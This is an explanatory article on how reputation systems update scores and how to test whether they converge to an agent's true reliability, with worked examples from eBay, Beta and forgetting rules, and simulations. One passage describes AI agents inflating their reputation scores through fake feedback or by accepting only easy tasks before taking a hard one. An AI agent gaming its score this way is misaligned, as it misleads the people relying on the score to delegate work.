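# Reputation Dynamics and Convergence: How to Judge Whether a Reputation System Learns the Truth About Agents

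## What a reputation score is for and why its movement matters

A reputation system records how people, firms or computer programs behaved in past dealings and turns those records into a score, which others consult before dealing with the same party. The best-known example is eBay's, where buyers have sixty days after a purchase to leave positive, neutral or negative feedback. eBay subtracts the seller's negatives from the positives to get a feedback score. Tadelis's *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms* shows the page of a seller with a score of 21,814 and 99.2% positive feedback. Airbnb and Uber collect ratings from both sides of each deal. Computer scientists have designed many similar systems for file-sharing networks and automated markets, where programs deal with other programs.

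An eBay seller with a better record can charge more for the same product, according to earlier research cited in *Reputation Dynamics and Convergence* (Hazard and Singh, 2009). Sellers therefore have a reason both to earn a good score and to fake one, and anyone who relies on a reputation system needs a way to tell whether its scores end up matching what the agents are really like. Christopher Hazard and Munindar Singh, then both computer scientists at North Carolina State University, proposed one.

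### An agent that completes 80% of its tasks

Suppose an agent completes 80% of the tasks it receives. The agent could be a person, a company or a program, as long as it acts and others have to decide whether to rely on it. They do not know the 80% figure and see only a record of which tasks the agent finished.

The agent with the record is the *target*. Whoever rates it, whether another agent or a central service such as eBay, is the *rater*. The 80% is the target's *reliability*, the true probability that it performs well in an interaction. The *score* is the number that the reputation system currently assigns to the target. The *update rule* is the formula that computes the new score from the old score and a new observation.

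A simple update rule sets the score to the share of tasks finished so far. If the target has finished 7 of its first 10 tasks, its score is 0.70. Finishing the eleventh raises the score to 8/11, about 0.73, and failing it lowers the score to 7/11, about 0.64. The rater has to store the number of tasks as well as the score to calculate the update. Designers can choose different rules for the same record. eBay's feedback score counts every transaction in the seller's history, while its percentage of positive feedback covers only the last twelve months, so when a long-standing seller becomes careless, the percentage drops visibly and the feedback score hardly changes.

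A target's score may not match its reliability. Over ten tasks, a target with a reliability of 80% finishes exactly eight only about 30% of the time, and about one time in eight it finishes six or fewer and looks much less reliable than it is. Scoring more tasks reduces this chance error. It does not help with a target that changes its behavior as its score changes, for reasons that depend on what produces the 80%.

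### Two explanations for the same record

Hazard and Singh call a target's lasting attributes its *type*: its abilities, costs, preferences and patience. Raters never see the type, and targets of very different types can have the same 80% record.

Perhaps the target always does its best but cannot do a fifth of the tasks. Raters then face *adverse selection*, the problem of telling apart targets whose quality is fixed but hidden. *Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008) gives the examples of a consultant who may or may not be clever and a chef who may or may not have a talent for recipes. Hazard and Singh's example is a computer on a file-sharing network with limited upload bandwidth. Because the target cannot change its quality, raters can use statistics to estimate it more accurately as they see more results.

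Or perhaps the target could finish every task but skips a fifth of them to save effort. This is *moral hazard*, in which the target could behave well but can gain by behaving badly, as when a talented chef buys cheap ingredients. Raters then need a way to deter bad behavior. Dellarocas (2005), in *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard*, studied markets in which everyone already knows the sellers' costs and abilities, so buyers have nothing to learn about type. A reputation system in such a market is meant to get sellers to make an effort as often as possible.

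These two jobs set different standards for the 80% agent. If ability determines that rate, the system does well when the score reaches 0.80 and stays there. If effort determines it, a score that stays at 0.80 is accurate, but the system has still failed, because the prospect of a better score should have led the agent to finish more tasks.

Most real targets mix the two. Hazard and Singh, in *An Architectural Approach to Combining Trust and Reputation* (2010), tried to measure the mixture in a small example where two sellers at an online auction each offer a laptop they claim to have refurbished. On average across the buyer and the two sellers, about $133 depended on who dealt with whom, and about $167 depended on what the parties then did, mainly whether the seller had really refurbished the laptop. By those figures, learning about sellers addresses about 44% of the stakes and disciplining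 them addresses 56%. (The paper prints the second share as .66, which doesn't match its dollar amounts.) Hazard and Singh concluded that a reputation system for this market should lean slightly towards discipline.

Whether discipline works depends on how much the target cares about its future. Economists measure this with a *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1 that is higher for more patient agents, meaning those who value the next period more relative to the present one. Tadelis works through a case with two sales a month apart. A buyer pays $15 in advance for something worth $25 to her, and shipping it costs the seller $5. Some sellers are always honest and the rest care only about profit. If there is only one sale, a profit-minded seller keeps the $15 and ships nothing. A buyer who knows this stands to gain $10 from an honest seller and lose $15 to a profit-minded one, so she should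 pay only if she thinks the seller is at least 60% likely to be honest.

With two sales, a profit-minded seller who cheats in the first month earns $15 and then nothing, because the buyer will not come back. A seller who ships in the first month earns $10 and gets a second sale, on which they can cheat for $15. If δ is the discount factor, shipping first is worth 10 + 15δ dollars, which is more than $15 when δ is above 1/3.

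The prospect of a second sale also makes the buyer more willing to pay. Suppose she expects every profit-minded seller to cheat at once. Let p be the chance that the seller is honest. With probability p she gains $10 now and $10 next month, and otherwise she loses $15, so she should pay when p(10 + 10δ) − 15(1 − p) is at least zero. For a very patient buyer, the threshold for p falls from 60% to about 43% (3/7).

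After the first month, the honest seller and the patient cheat have each made one sale and honoured it, so any score computed from their records is the same for both. The cheat's second buyer, who relies on that record, loses $15 even though the cheat did honour the first sale. We can therefore infer little about a strategic target from its score at a single moment, because its behaviour depends on both its current score and how much it would still gain from a better one.

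*Intertemporal Discount Factors as a Measure of Trustworthiness in Electronic Commerce* (Hazard and Singh, 2011) proves that, under fairly general assumptions, a rational agent's discount factor, which reflects its patience, is a direct measure of its trustworthiness. The result applies to agents that can choose how they behave, so more patience would not help a target that fails a fifth of its tasks because they are too hard.

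### Testing against a list of attacks

Before 2009, researchers usually tested a new reputation system by simulating a market, adding some badly behaved agents, and reporting the agents' utility (how well off they ended up, often simply their profit). The researchers also chose the bad behaviour. In their review of this literature, Hazard and Singh kept finding the same few attacks: misbehaving at random a fixed share of the time, building up a good reputation and then exploiting it, dropping a bad reputation by opening a new account, Sybil attacks (one agent runs many false identities), collusion, and cheating only on valuable deals. Surveys also focused on attacks. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, by Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, classifies the attacks and compares systems by which ones each addresses.

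*Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) shows how much the choice of attack matters when testing a reputation system. Kerr and Cohen built a market with 100 buyers and three groups of 250 sellers. One group was honest, one cheated on each sale with probability one half, and one followed a deliberate plan, such as being honest on small sales and cheating on large ones. They tested five reputation systems in this market by comparing cheaters' profits with honest sellers'. Most of the systems looked sound against the random cheaters, which are the usual test, and honest sellers earned more. Every system failed in several ways against the planners, who earned more than honest sellers. This happened even though Kerr and Cohen had not tuned the plans and had all buyers report truthfully, which made the systems' task easier.

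The more lasting lesson is their own caveat that a successful attack proves a weakness exists, but a failed one doesn't prove the system is secure. A system that survives a list of ten attacks may still fail against an eleventh that its designers didn't think of.

Besides the missing attacks, Hazard and Singh object that researchers had no common measure for comparing reputation systems. *Macau*, the shorter 2013 version of their work, calls the prevailing practice "ad hoc". Each paper used its own market and its own attackers, so profit figures from different papers could not be compared. Direct comparisons were rare, and many covered three or fewer rival systems. Hazard and Singh suspect this is partly because papers often left out how performance, reputation and the value of a deal relate to each other, so anyone who wanted to rebuild a system had to guess. A shared testbed existed, but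 its results depended on much besides the reputation system.

Some researchers had tried more general approaches. Altman and Tennenholtz used axioms to prove that a ranking system cannot satisfy both transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, two desirable requirements. Resnick and Sami put an upper bound on the damage a Sybil attacker can do. Hazard and Singh grant that both approaches give strong results, but think that axioms become unmanageable for realistic systems and that the damage bounds don't account for agents that time their good and bad behaviour.

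### Following the score instead

A reputation system should help people predict how a target will act and give the target a reason to behave well. A score that never changes can do neither, and Hazard and Singh proposed studying how scores move. They treat each system as a black box with two functions. One returns the target's new score after a given action, and the other returns the reward that a target with a given score can expect for an action. An evaluator can use these to find the target's best action at any score, and the score that results. Repeating this step traces the score's path from any starting point. The evaluator doesn't have to invent attacks, because the method works out the target's behaviour from its own interest.

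Suppose the 80% agent joins three different systems. In the first, its score reaches about 0.80 within thirty tasks, wherever it began, and stays there. In the second, its score ends near 0.80 if the early raters thought well of it and near zero if they did not, because nobody hires a badly rated agent and so it cannot recover. In the third, the agent works carefully until its score is high, works carelessly until the score has dropped, and then repeats the cycle. A simulation that reports only average profit might rate the three about equally, but someone deciding today whether to hire the agent would want to know which system the score came from. Hazard and Singh turned such differences into four measurable criteria: whether better targets get better scores, whether errors shrink, whether scores settle quickly, and whether the final score is independent of the rater's first guess.

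Economists had reached a similar view of what matters. According to Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, whether reputation leads to efficient trade depends on four factors, including how fast buyers learn from outcomes and the seller's discount factor.

The proposal requires the evaluator to have an explicit model of what the target gains and loses. Its results also vary with the environment, and finding the target's best plan quickly becomes computationally demanding. Hazard and Singh's claim to examine the entire strategy space applies only to the strategies in their model. In their 2013 experiments, the target could only do a favour or withhold it. Kerr and Cohen had meanwhile found a tactic in which a seller offers the same goods through many accounts and crowds out its rivals without ever cheating a buyer. Each account earns its good score honestly, so a test that pairs one target with one rater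 would not detect the tactic. Lists of attacks are therefore still useful, especially for tricks that involve many identities.

The question matters again in 2026 because several proposals for dividing work among AI agents rely on reputation scores. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, would use them to filter candidates for a task and to decide how much freedom the chosen agent gets. Low scorers would work under spending caps and mandatory oversight, and high scorers with little intervention. Fake feedback is already a problem among AI agents registered on Ethereum under the ERC-8004 standard. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that it inflates scores most for the agents that offer actual services, which are the ones customers are most likely to choose. An agent can also raise its score without fake feedback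 by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, as Tomašev and colleagues point out. The 80% agent could do this, finish nearly everything it accepts, reach a score close to 1, and then take a hard job that it will probably fail.

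## Deciding what the score should converge to

A score earned on easy tasks can be accurate for those tasks and still not help a customer with a hard job. So an evaluator has to decide what the right score is before asking whether the system converges to it. For the 80% agent, whether the right score is 0.80 depends on where the 80% comes from.

### What the true value could be

The simplest candidate is a fixed probability of success. *The Dynamics of Reputation Systems* (Ban and Linial, 2010) defines an expert's "expertise" as the probability that the expert's service meets a user's requirements. It treats this probability as fixed and hidden, and assumes that the expert cannot do better and has no reason to do worse. If the system records every interaction, the share of successes is an unbiased estimate, meaning that its average over all the records the expert might have produced equals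 the true probability. A fixed probability is the right target when ability or equipment sets the success rate, as with limited upload bandwidth.

Even a fixed success probability holds only for a particular mix of tasks. Suppose the 80% agent finishes 95% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and two thirds of its tasks are easy, which gives the overall rate of 80%. If only half its tasks are easy, the rate drops to 72.5%, although the agent's ability has not changed. *MiniRep* (2026), which uses reputation to weight the answers of debating language models, points out that the reliability of these models depends heavily on the task. For them it makes more sense to keep a separate target for each kind of task.

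The probability may also change over time. ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, give the example of an agent that switches between normal service and a do-not-disturb mode. They model such agents with a hidden Markov model, in which the agent moves at random between several states that observers cannot see, each with its own success probability. The score could then estimate either the probability that the next interaction succeeds or the long-run average success probability.

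In one of their examples, the four states have success probabilities of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and the agent spends a quarter of its time in each, so the long-run average is 0.5. If the agent rarely changes state, 0.5 is a bad forecast for the next task, because an agent that stays in the best state will succeed and one that stays in the worst will fail. If the agent is equally likely to be in any state next time, 0.5 is the right forecast for every task. Someone hiring for one job tomorrow therefore wants the current probability, while someone signing a long contract may prefer the average.

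*Using Change Detection to Adapt to Dynamically Changing Trustees* (Parhizkar, Nikravan and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations in which this choice affects the results. One buyer dealt repeatedly with whichever of ten agents had the best score, and in the harshest version eight of the ten could change. The simulations compared a score that weighs the whole record equally with one that uses a *forgetting factor*, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies old evidence each time new evidence arrives. When the changeable agents behaved well up to some moment and badly afterwards, forgetting cut the share of failed interactions from 38.3% to 32.5%. When they picked good or bad behaviour at random for every interaction, forgetting raised it from 30.6% to 32.7%. Such an agent looks erratic, but its success probability is fixed halfway between its good and bad values, so old evidence about it is as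 relevant as new evidence.

If the target chooses how to behave, the 80% depends partly on the reputation system. The same agent might finish 95% of its tasks under a system that punished failure more. Hazard and Singh therefore treat the target's type as what the system should learn. A type includes costs, preferences and patience, so a score cannot equal it, but each type can lead to a final score, ideally one that no other type shares.

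They also need a way to rank types, so they imagine a rater with unlimited patience. One type is better than another if this rater would earn more per period, on average, from dealing with it forever. The patience matters because someone who refuses a favour to an impatient partner may be greedy, or may only doubt that the partner will return it. A perfectly patient partner rules out the second explanation. This measure ranks agents by discount factor where they simply exchange favours, and by value for money where they are sellers with fixed quality and prices.

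A correct ranking is often enough because, as Ban and Linial note, users typically just pick the best expert available. Parhizkar and colleagues show that average error can badly mislead such users. For example, nine agents have a reliability of 0.2 and one has 0.6. System A gives each of the nine a score of 0.2 and the good agent 0. System B gives the good agent 0.4 and the others 0. System A's average error is 0.06 and System B's is 0.2, but a user who always picks the agent with the top score succeeds 20% of the time with A and 60% with B.

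Someone deciding whether to deal at all needs more than a ranking. The buyer in Tadelis's example should pay only if the seller is at least 60% likely to be honest, and even the best of ten sellers may fall short of that.

### Six things that people call convergence

Let p be the target's reliability and sₙ its score after n observations. The table uses the next-reputation function Ω, which maps a target's current score to its next score, given how the target chooses to act.

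| What happens | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The score approaches the reliability | for every tolerance ε > 0, the probability that p − ε < sₙ < p + ε goes to 1 as n grows |
| The score settles into a stationary distribution | the distribution of sₙ approaches some π, and if sₙ follows π, so does sₙ₊₁ |
| The score reaches a fixpoint | Ω(s) = s |
| Raters come to agree | sₙ(A) − sₙ(B) → 0, whatever raters A and B believed at the start |
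| The ranking becomes correct | if pᵢ > pⱼ, then sₙ(i) > sₙ(j) for every n past some point |
| A calculation stops changing | t(k+1) − t(k) → 0 as the number of computing steps k grows, with the data held fixed |

Only the top row compares the score with p itself. The ranking row uses only the order of the reliabilities, and the other four rows don't use reliabilities at all, so none of these five can replace the top row.

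*Stationary distribution.* A rule might start with two imaginary observations, one success and one failure, that never fade, and multiply the weight of all earlier real observations by 0.9 whenever a new one arrives. The total weight of the real observations then levels off at ten (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10). For the 80% agent, that means eight successes and two failures on average, and the imaginary pair brings the score to 9/12, or 0.75. The score keeps fluctuating around 0.75 however many tasks the agent does.

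The same thing happens in chess, where the Elo system moves points from loser to winner after each game and a constant K sets how many. *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (Cortez and Tossounian, 2026) proves that if players' skills stay fixed, the ratings approach a single stationary distribution exponentially fast. It also notes that a player's average rating under that distribution typically differs from their true skill. The paper's bound on the average error shrinks with the square root of K, so for small K, cutting K to a quarter halves the bound, but each game then moves the ratings less.

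A system that gives everyone 0.5 and never updates is always at a fixpoint. *Analytical and Empirical Study of Herding Effects in Recommendation Systems* (Xie, Zhong et al., 2024) gives a less artificial example. The whole population's opinions of a product average 4.36 out of 5, and only 1% of users think it deserves a 1. Each user after the first copies the ratings so far, so if the first rating is a 1, every later rating is too, and the average stays at 1. The paper also proves that the ratings converge to the true distribution of opinions with probability 1 if the averaging rule is suitable and herding is never total.

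Hazard and Singh's accuracy criterion measures how far the next score is from the score's own fixpoint, averaged over all starting scores. A system that quickly takes the 80% agent to 0.5 can therefore do as well on this criterion as one that quickly takes the agent to 0.80. Their separate requirement that better types get better final scores has to rule out bad fixpoints.

*Agreement.* Suppose raters stop observing the agent and just keep averaging each other's opinions. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) shows that such groups reach a consensus under mild conditions, and that in a growing society the consensus approaches the truth only if the most influential member's share of it shrinks to zero. For example, suppose one famous rater is connected to everyone else, the others are connected only to the famous one, and everyone gives equal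 weight to their own opinion and each of their contacts' opinions. In a large group, the famous rater's first opinion makes up a third of the final consensus, however many others join. If that opinion was 0.20 and the others averaged a correct 0.80, everyone ends up at 0.60. They get there quickly, because the disagreement roughly halves each round. Golub and Jackson found no general link between the speed of consensus and its accuracy.

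*Ranking.* System B above ranks the best agent first but gives it a score of 0.4 when its reliability is 0.6. A ranking test can also be too easy to pass. The formula in Hazard and Singh requires only that a better type's final score be worth at least as much to the rater as a worse type's, so a system that gives every type the same score satisfies it.

In EigenTrust, a reputation system for file-sharing networks, a peer's score is the sum of other peers' opinions of it, each weighted by the score of the peer who holds it. Since every score depends on the others, a computer starts from a guess and recalculates until the scores stop changing. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, reports that this took fewer than ten rounds for 1,000 simulated peers. Peers exchange no files during those rounds. The computer only works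 out the scores that follow from the existing ratings, and it is mathematically guaranteed to finish whether those ratings are true or false. EigenTrust scores also add up to 1, so with 1,000 peers the average is 0.001 whether the typical peer sends good files 80% of the time or 20%.

Published claims mix these meanings or leave out the one that matters. *M3-BENCH* (2026), which tests how language-model agents behave in games that mix cooperation and competition, justifies playing 50 rounds per pairing by the stability of its results. One of its scores stays within 0.01 of its final value after about 40 rounds, and the ranking after 30 rounds correlates above 0.95 with the final ranking. That is a sensible reason to stop at 50, since more play would probably change little. But it only compares the scores with themselves, and because the final figures include the earlier rounds, the earlier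 and final figures would be fairly close anyway.

Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, proposes a system in which AI agents vote on what enters a shared knowledge base, and argues that honest agents will end up with higher scores than malicious ones. The argument combines scores approaching a probability, an EigenTrust calculation converging, and a ranking becoming correct. But the probability is how often an agent's vote matches the group's decision. Johnson's simulation counts a vote as correct if it agrees with the weighted majority, with 15% of these verdicts flipped at random. If the majority is right 70% of the time, an agent that is always right would approach a score of 0.64, while one that always sides with the majority would approach 0.85. Johnson does penalise agents who approved an item that a later dispute removes, but this only helps if someone disputes the item. Johnson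 also admits that the argument is circular, because it assumes honest agents already hold most of the voting weight.

By contrast, *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) reports the kind of result shown in the table's top row. In simulations with faulty agents of known accuracy, final scores differed from that accuracy by 0.017 on average.

### Four numbers to report

*Bias* is the average score minus the reliability, and *variance* is the average squared distance of the score from its own average. Both averages are over many repetitions of the same test, because a low score from a single run could be due to bias or chance. Parhizkar and colleagues averaged 100 runs of each setting, and Johnson used 30.

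The rule that settles around 0.75 has a bias of −0.05 for the 80% agent. Its variance is about 0.0058, a standard deviation of 0.076. ElSalamouny and colleagues measure error as the expected squared difference between the real and the estimated probability. When the reliability is fixed, this equals the squared bias plus the variance, here about 0.0083. If the reliability drifts, the measure still works with the current probability in place of p. It helps to report bias and variance separately because more evidence reduces the variance but cannot remove the bias of a rule like this one.

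*Time to tolerance* is the number of interactions after which the score stays within some distance ε of the reliability, with a stated probability. The definition requires the score to stay there because an early score can match the reliability by chance. If the score is the share of tasks finished, the 80% agent scores exactly 0.80 after five tasks about 41% of the time, and the next task always moves it away. It takes about 250 tasks for the score to be within 0.05 of 0.80 in 95% of runs, and about 320 for 95% of runs to have entered that band for good. The rule that settles around 0.75 has no time to tolerance at this setting, because its score is inside the band less than half the time even in the long run.

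*Recovery time* is the same count, started when the target changes. Suppose an agent finishes tasks at a rate of 80% for 100 tasks and then drops to 30%. With the plain share of tasks finished, the average score takes another 900 tasks to come within 0.05 of the new rate. With the 0.9 forgetting rule, it takes 31.

Parhizkar and colleagues used several patterns of change that suit this measure. Agents turned bad once, turned bad and then good again, or alternated between good and bad at regular intervals. In another version, the best agents turned bad, which is harder on a buyer who has learned to rely on them.

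An evaluator also has to say which copy of the score they are tracking over time. In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, the system calculates how much an old score has faded when someone looks it up, but saves the faded value only when a new rating arrives. Fresh lookups therefore show the score drifting smoothly back towards its starting value, while the saved copy stays the same until the next rating and then jumps.

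### Turning "scores converge" into a test

For an agent whose ability sets its success rate, the claim could be the following. The agent starts with a score of 0.5 and finishes each task with probability 0.80, independently of other tasks. From task 100 onwards, its score at any given task is between 0.70 and 0.90 in at least 95% of runs. If its success probability drops to 0.30 after task 100, then starting 200 tasks after the drop, its score at any given task is between 0.20 and 0.40 in at least 95% of runs.

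Every number in this claim is debatable, but a system can now fail it. Three versions of the rule with the two imaginary observations give different results. With no forgetting, about 99% of runs are in the right range at task 100, but under 1% are 200 tasks after the drop. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, only about three quarters of runs are in range either time, because the score jumps around too much. A factor of 0.98 passes both parts, with about 97% of runs in range each time. "Scores converge" would have fairly described all three versions, at least for an agent that never changes.

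The numbers in the claim must also be achievable. Even a system that restarted its record at the exact moment of the drop would need about 80 tasks to estimate the new rate this precisely, so a system could meet a promise to recover within 20 tasks only by luck.

If the agent skips a fifth of its tasks by choice, the claim should not include 0.80, since the agent would skip a different share under a different system. The claim has to be about types instead. For example, of two agents who differ only in patience, the one with a discount factor of 0.8 ends with a higher score than the one with 0.5, whatever their starting scores. Testing this claim requires agents that choose their own behaviour, not simulated agents that fail at random one time in five.

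## How averaging and forgetting rules learn a reliability

The three rules in the test above started from the same two imaginary observations and differed only in how fast old evidence lost weight, yet only the one with a forgetting factor of 0.98 passed both parts. The reason is easier to see if we write an update rule as a correction to the old score:

new score = old score + step × (outcome − old score)

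Each outcome, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, moves the score a fraction of the way toward it. If that fraction shrinks as the record grows, the score can settle on a fixed reliability, but later changes in the agent barely move it. If the fraction stays the same, the score never settles, but it reacts as fast after ten thousand tasks as after ten.

### Counting successes and failures

The best-known rule with a shrinking step is the Beta rule. Jøsang and Ismail derived it from standard statistics in *The Beta Reputation System* (2002) because they thought most other systems were ad hoc.

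Suppose a rater has seen g successes and b failures. If outcomes are independent and each task succeeds with probability p, the chance of any particular record with those counts is pᵍ(1 − p)ᵇ. A rater who knows nothing about the agent beforehand can treat every p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. By Bayes' theorem, each value of p is then plausible in proportion to pᵍ(1 − p)ᵇ. That curve is a Beta distribution with parameters g + 1 and b + 1, and the score is its average:

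score = (g + 1) / (g + b + 2)

This score is also the probability that the next task succeeds, given the record. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real ones, so seven successes and one failure give 8/10. (Jøsang and Ismail call 0.8 the most likely value, but it is the curve's average. The curve peaks at 7/8, the plain share of successes.) Mui, Mohtashemi and Halberstadt (2002), in *A Computational Model of Trust and Reputation*, arrived at the same formula for two agents who have never met, and *MiniRep* still uses it as a baseline.

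The prior pulls the score towards 0.5, and the pull fades as evidence accumulates. After n tasks, the 80% agent's average score is (0.8n + 1)/(n + 2), which is too low by 0.6/(n + 2). The error is 0.05 after 10 tasks and 0.01 after 58.

At this stage the imaginary observations make the score more accurate overall, because they also damp chance swings. After ten tasks, the mean squared error of the Beta score is 0.0136, against 0.016 for the plain share of successes. They distort the scores of very reliable agents more. An agent that never fails has a score of (n + 1)/(n + 2), so it needs 98 tasks to reach 0.99. The effect of a stronger prior also lasts longer. If the rater starts with ten imaginary successes and ten imaginary failures, the 80% agent's score is on average 0.20 too low after ten tasks and still 0.05 too low after 100.

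To see why the score converges, we can split it into two parts:

score = [n/(n + 2)] × (share of successes) + [2/(n + 2)] × ½

As n grows, the second part vanishes and the weight on the share of successes approaches 1, so the score approaches the same value as the share. The share has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/n. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the share is more than ε away from p is at most p(1 − p)/(nε²). For the 80% agent and ε = 0.05, this bound is 64/n, which goes to zero. The Beta rule therefore converges in the strict sense, with the score approaching the reliability itself.

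The proof requires that reliability is fixed, outcomes are independent and records are accurate. If an agent's reliability is 0.8 and raters record one outcome in ten wrongly, the share of recorded successes approaches 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and more tasks make the raters more confident in this wrong estimate.

### How many observations are enough

Chebyshev's inequality proves convergence but greatly overstates how long it takes. After a few dozen tasks the share of successes is roughly normally distributed, so it lies within 1.96 standard deviations of p about 95% of the time. Setting 1.96 × √(0.16/n) equal to 0.05 gives n = 246, hence the earlier figure of about 250 tasks. By then the uniform prior shifts the estimate by only 0.0024.

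That calculation uses the 80% that the rater is trying to discover. Mui and colleagues avoid this with the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound, which holds whatever the reliability is. For the share of successes to be within ε of p with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

encounters. With ε and δ both 0.05, that is 738, three times as many as 246. Some of the difference is the price of not knowing p, since even the normal approximation needs 385 tasks when the reliability is 0.5, the hardest case. The rest is slack in the bound.

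Mui and colleagues give an estimate full weight if it is based on at least m encounters, and proportionally less if it is based on fewer. Following this rule exactly would waste a good deal of usable evidence. After 100 tasks the weight would be only 0.14, even though the 80% agent's share of successes is usually within 0.08 of the truth by then.

A bigger problem is that the bound assumes independent outcomes, which Mui and colleagues admit in a footnote is unrealistic for two agents who deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose the 80% agent succeeds 90% of the time after a success and 40% of the time after a failure. Its long-run rate is still 80%, and its score still converges to 0.80. But because each outcome now depends partly on the one before, the rater needs about 740 tasks instead of 246 for the same margin, and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

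Raters can also change what the score converges to. In Jøsang and Ismail's system, feedback can be partly positive and partly negative, and its weight can depend on the value of the deal, so that trivial deals don't dominate. The 80% agent might finish 95% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, with two easy tasks for every hard one. If a hard task counts five times as much as an easy one, the score converges to about 0.63. That score suits a customer who cares about the share of value delivered, but it would mislead one who wants to know how often the agent finishes.

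### Letting old evidence fade

Under the Beta rule, the step is 1/3 for the first task and 1/203 for the 201st. An agent with a long record can therefore start cheating and keep a good score for some time. Yu, van der Schaar and Sayed (2014), in *Information-Sharing over Adaptive Networks with Self-interested Agents*, make this complaint about totals like eBay's and averages like Amazon's. Their own agents, which decide whether to share data with their neighbours at some cost, use an exponential moving average:

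new score = λ × old score + (1 − λ) × outcome

Here λ is the weight on the past, and the step is always 1 − λ. If we apply the formula repeatedly, the latest outcome has weight 1 − λ, the one before it λ(1 − λ), the one before that λ²(1 − λ), and so on. After n tasks the starting score has weight λⁿ.

The half-life h is the number of tasks after which an old score has lost half its weight. Solving λʰ = ½ gives h = ln(½)/ln(λ), which is 6.6 tasks when λ is 0.9. If the 80% agent starts at 0.5, its average score after n tasks is 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.9ⁿ, which comes within 0.05 of the truth after about 17 tasks. The Beta rule gets that close after 10 because its early steps are larger.

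The average error keeps shrinking towards zero, but the noise does not. Each outcome has variance p(1 − p), and the variance of the score adds these up with squared weights:

(1 − λ)² p(1 − p) × (1 + λ² + λ⁴ + …) = p(1 − p) × (1 − λ)/(1 + λ)

For the 80% agent and λ = 0.9, this variance is 0.0084, a standard deviation of 0.09. A plain average of 19 tasks is equally noisy, since (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) = 19. The moving average is no more precise even after a million tasks.

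Mundinger and Le Boudec (2018), in *Analysis of a Reputation System for Mobile Ad-Hoc Networks with Liars*, give a short argument that such a score can't converge to a constant. The next score always has two possible values, one for each outcome, and the difference between them never shrinks. With λ = 0.9, a success always leaves the score 0.1 higher than a failure would have. Mundinger and Le Boudec still prefer fading evidence because it lets the score follow changes in behaviour and because, in their model of wireless devices that relay each other's messages, the starting score makes no difference in the long run. This independence from the starting score is one of Hazard and Singh's four criteria.

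| Weight on the past (λ) | Half-life, in tasks | Plain average with the same noise | Standard deviation for the 80% agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.9 | 6 tasks | 0.17 |
| 0.85 | 4.3 | 12 tasks | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 19 tasks | 0.09 |
| 0.98 | 34 | 99 tasks | 0.04 |
| 0.992 | 86 | 249 tasks | 0.025 |

The half-life is always about 35% of the number in the third column, so halving the variance doubles the half-life. Keeping the 80% agent's score within 0.05 of the truth 95% of the time requires a λ of about 0.992.

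Recent systems for language-model agents have much shorter memories. *MiniRep* puts a weight of 0.15 on new feedback, so λ is 0.85. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), agents rate one another after each game in a series of negotiations, and two of the three rating methods use λ = 0.7. The feedback can take any value between 0 and 1, so it is less noisy than the pass-or-fail outcomes in the table. Even so, a score with a half-life of two games mostly reflects the last few games rather than long-run reliability, though that may be what a negotiator wants.

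### The price of reacting quickly

Suppose an agent's reliability is 0.9 for 200 interactions and then falls to 0.3. After m more interactions, the expected value of its plain average is (180 + 0.3m)/(200 + m), which falls to 0.6, halfway to the new rate, after 200 interactions. The expected value of a moving average with λ = 0.9 is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9ᵐ, which falls to 0.6 after about seven. The plain average takes 2,200 interactions to come within 0.05 of the new rate, and the moving average takes 24.

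Because the moving average responds this quickly, it also reacts to bad luck when the agent has not changed. The 80% agent fails three tasks in a row by chance about once every 155 tasks. If its moving average was 0.80 beforehand, three failures lower it to 0.58. An agent whose reliability had dropped from 0.8 to 0.3 would on average need five or six tasks to fall that far, so the rater cannot tell from the score whether an agent was unlucky or became less reliable. The same three failures would lower a plain average over 200 tasks from 0.80 to 0.79.

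A shorter memory makes the score swing more. ElSalamouny and colleagues give the example of a Beta rule with a forgetting factor of 0.5, which halves the weight of old evidence at each new observation. After five successes in a row, the score is 0.75, compared with 0.86 without forgetting. A single failure then lowers it to just under 0.5, compared with 0.75 without forgetting.

A rater could instead average only the latest outcomes, as eBay does with its twelve-month percentage. A window of 19 tasks is as noisy as the moving average with λ = 0.9. After the fall from 0.9 to 0.3, the window takes ten interactions to get halfway to the new rate, while the moving average takes seven. But the window comes within 0.05 of the new rate after 18 interactions instead of 24, because it drops old outcomes completely, while the moving average only reduces their weight. The rater has to store 19 outcomes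 per target instead of one number, which matters mainly when there are many targets.

Choosing λ is harder than analysing it. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (2014) criticises exponential discounting because a programmer has to tune the factor by hand, and proposes updating trust directly from incoming evidence instead. ElSalamouny and colleagues quote an earlier rule of thumb, λ = 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of observations over which the agent's behaviour stays the same, but point out that nobody explains how to estimate m.

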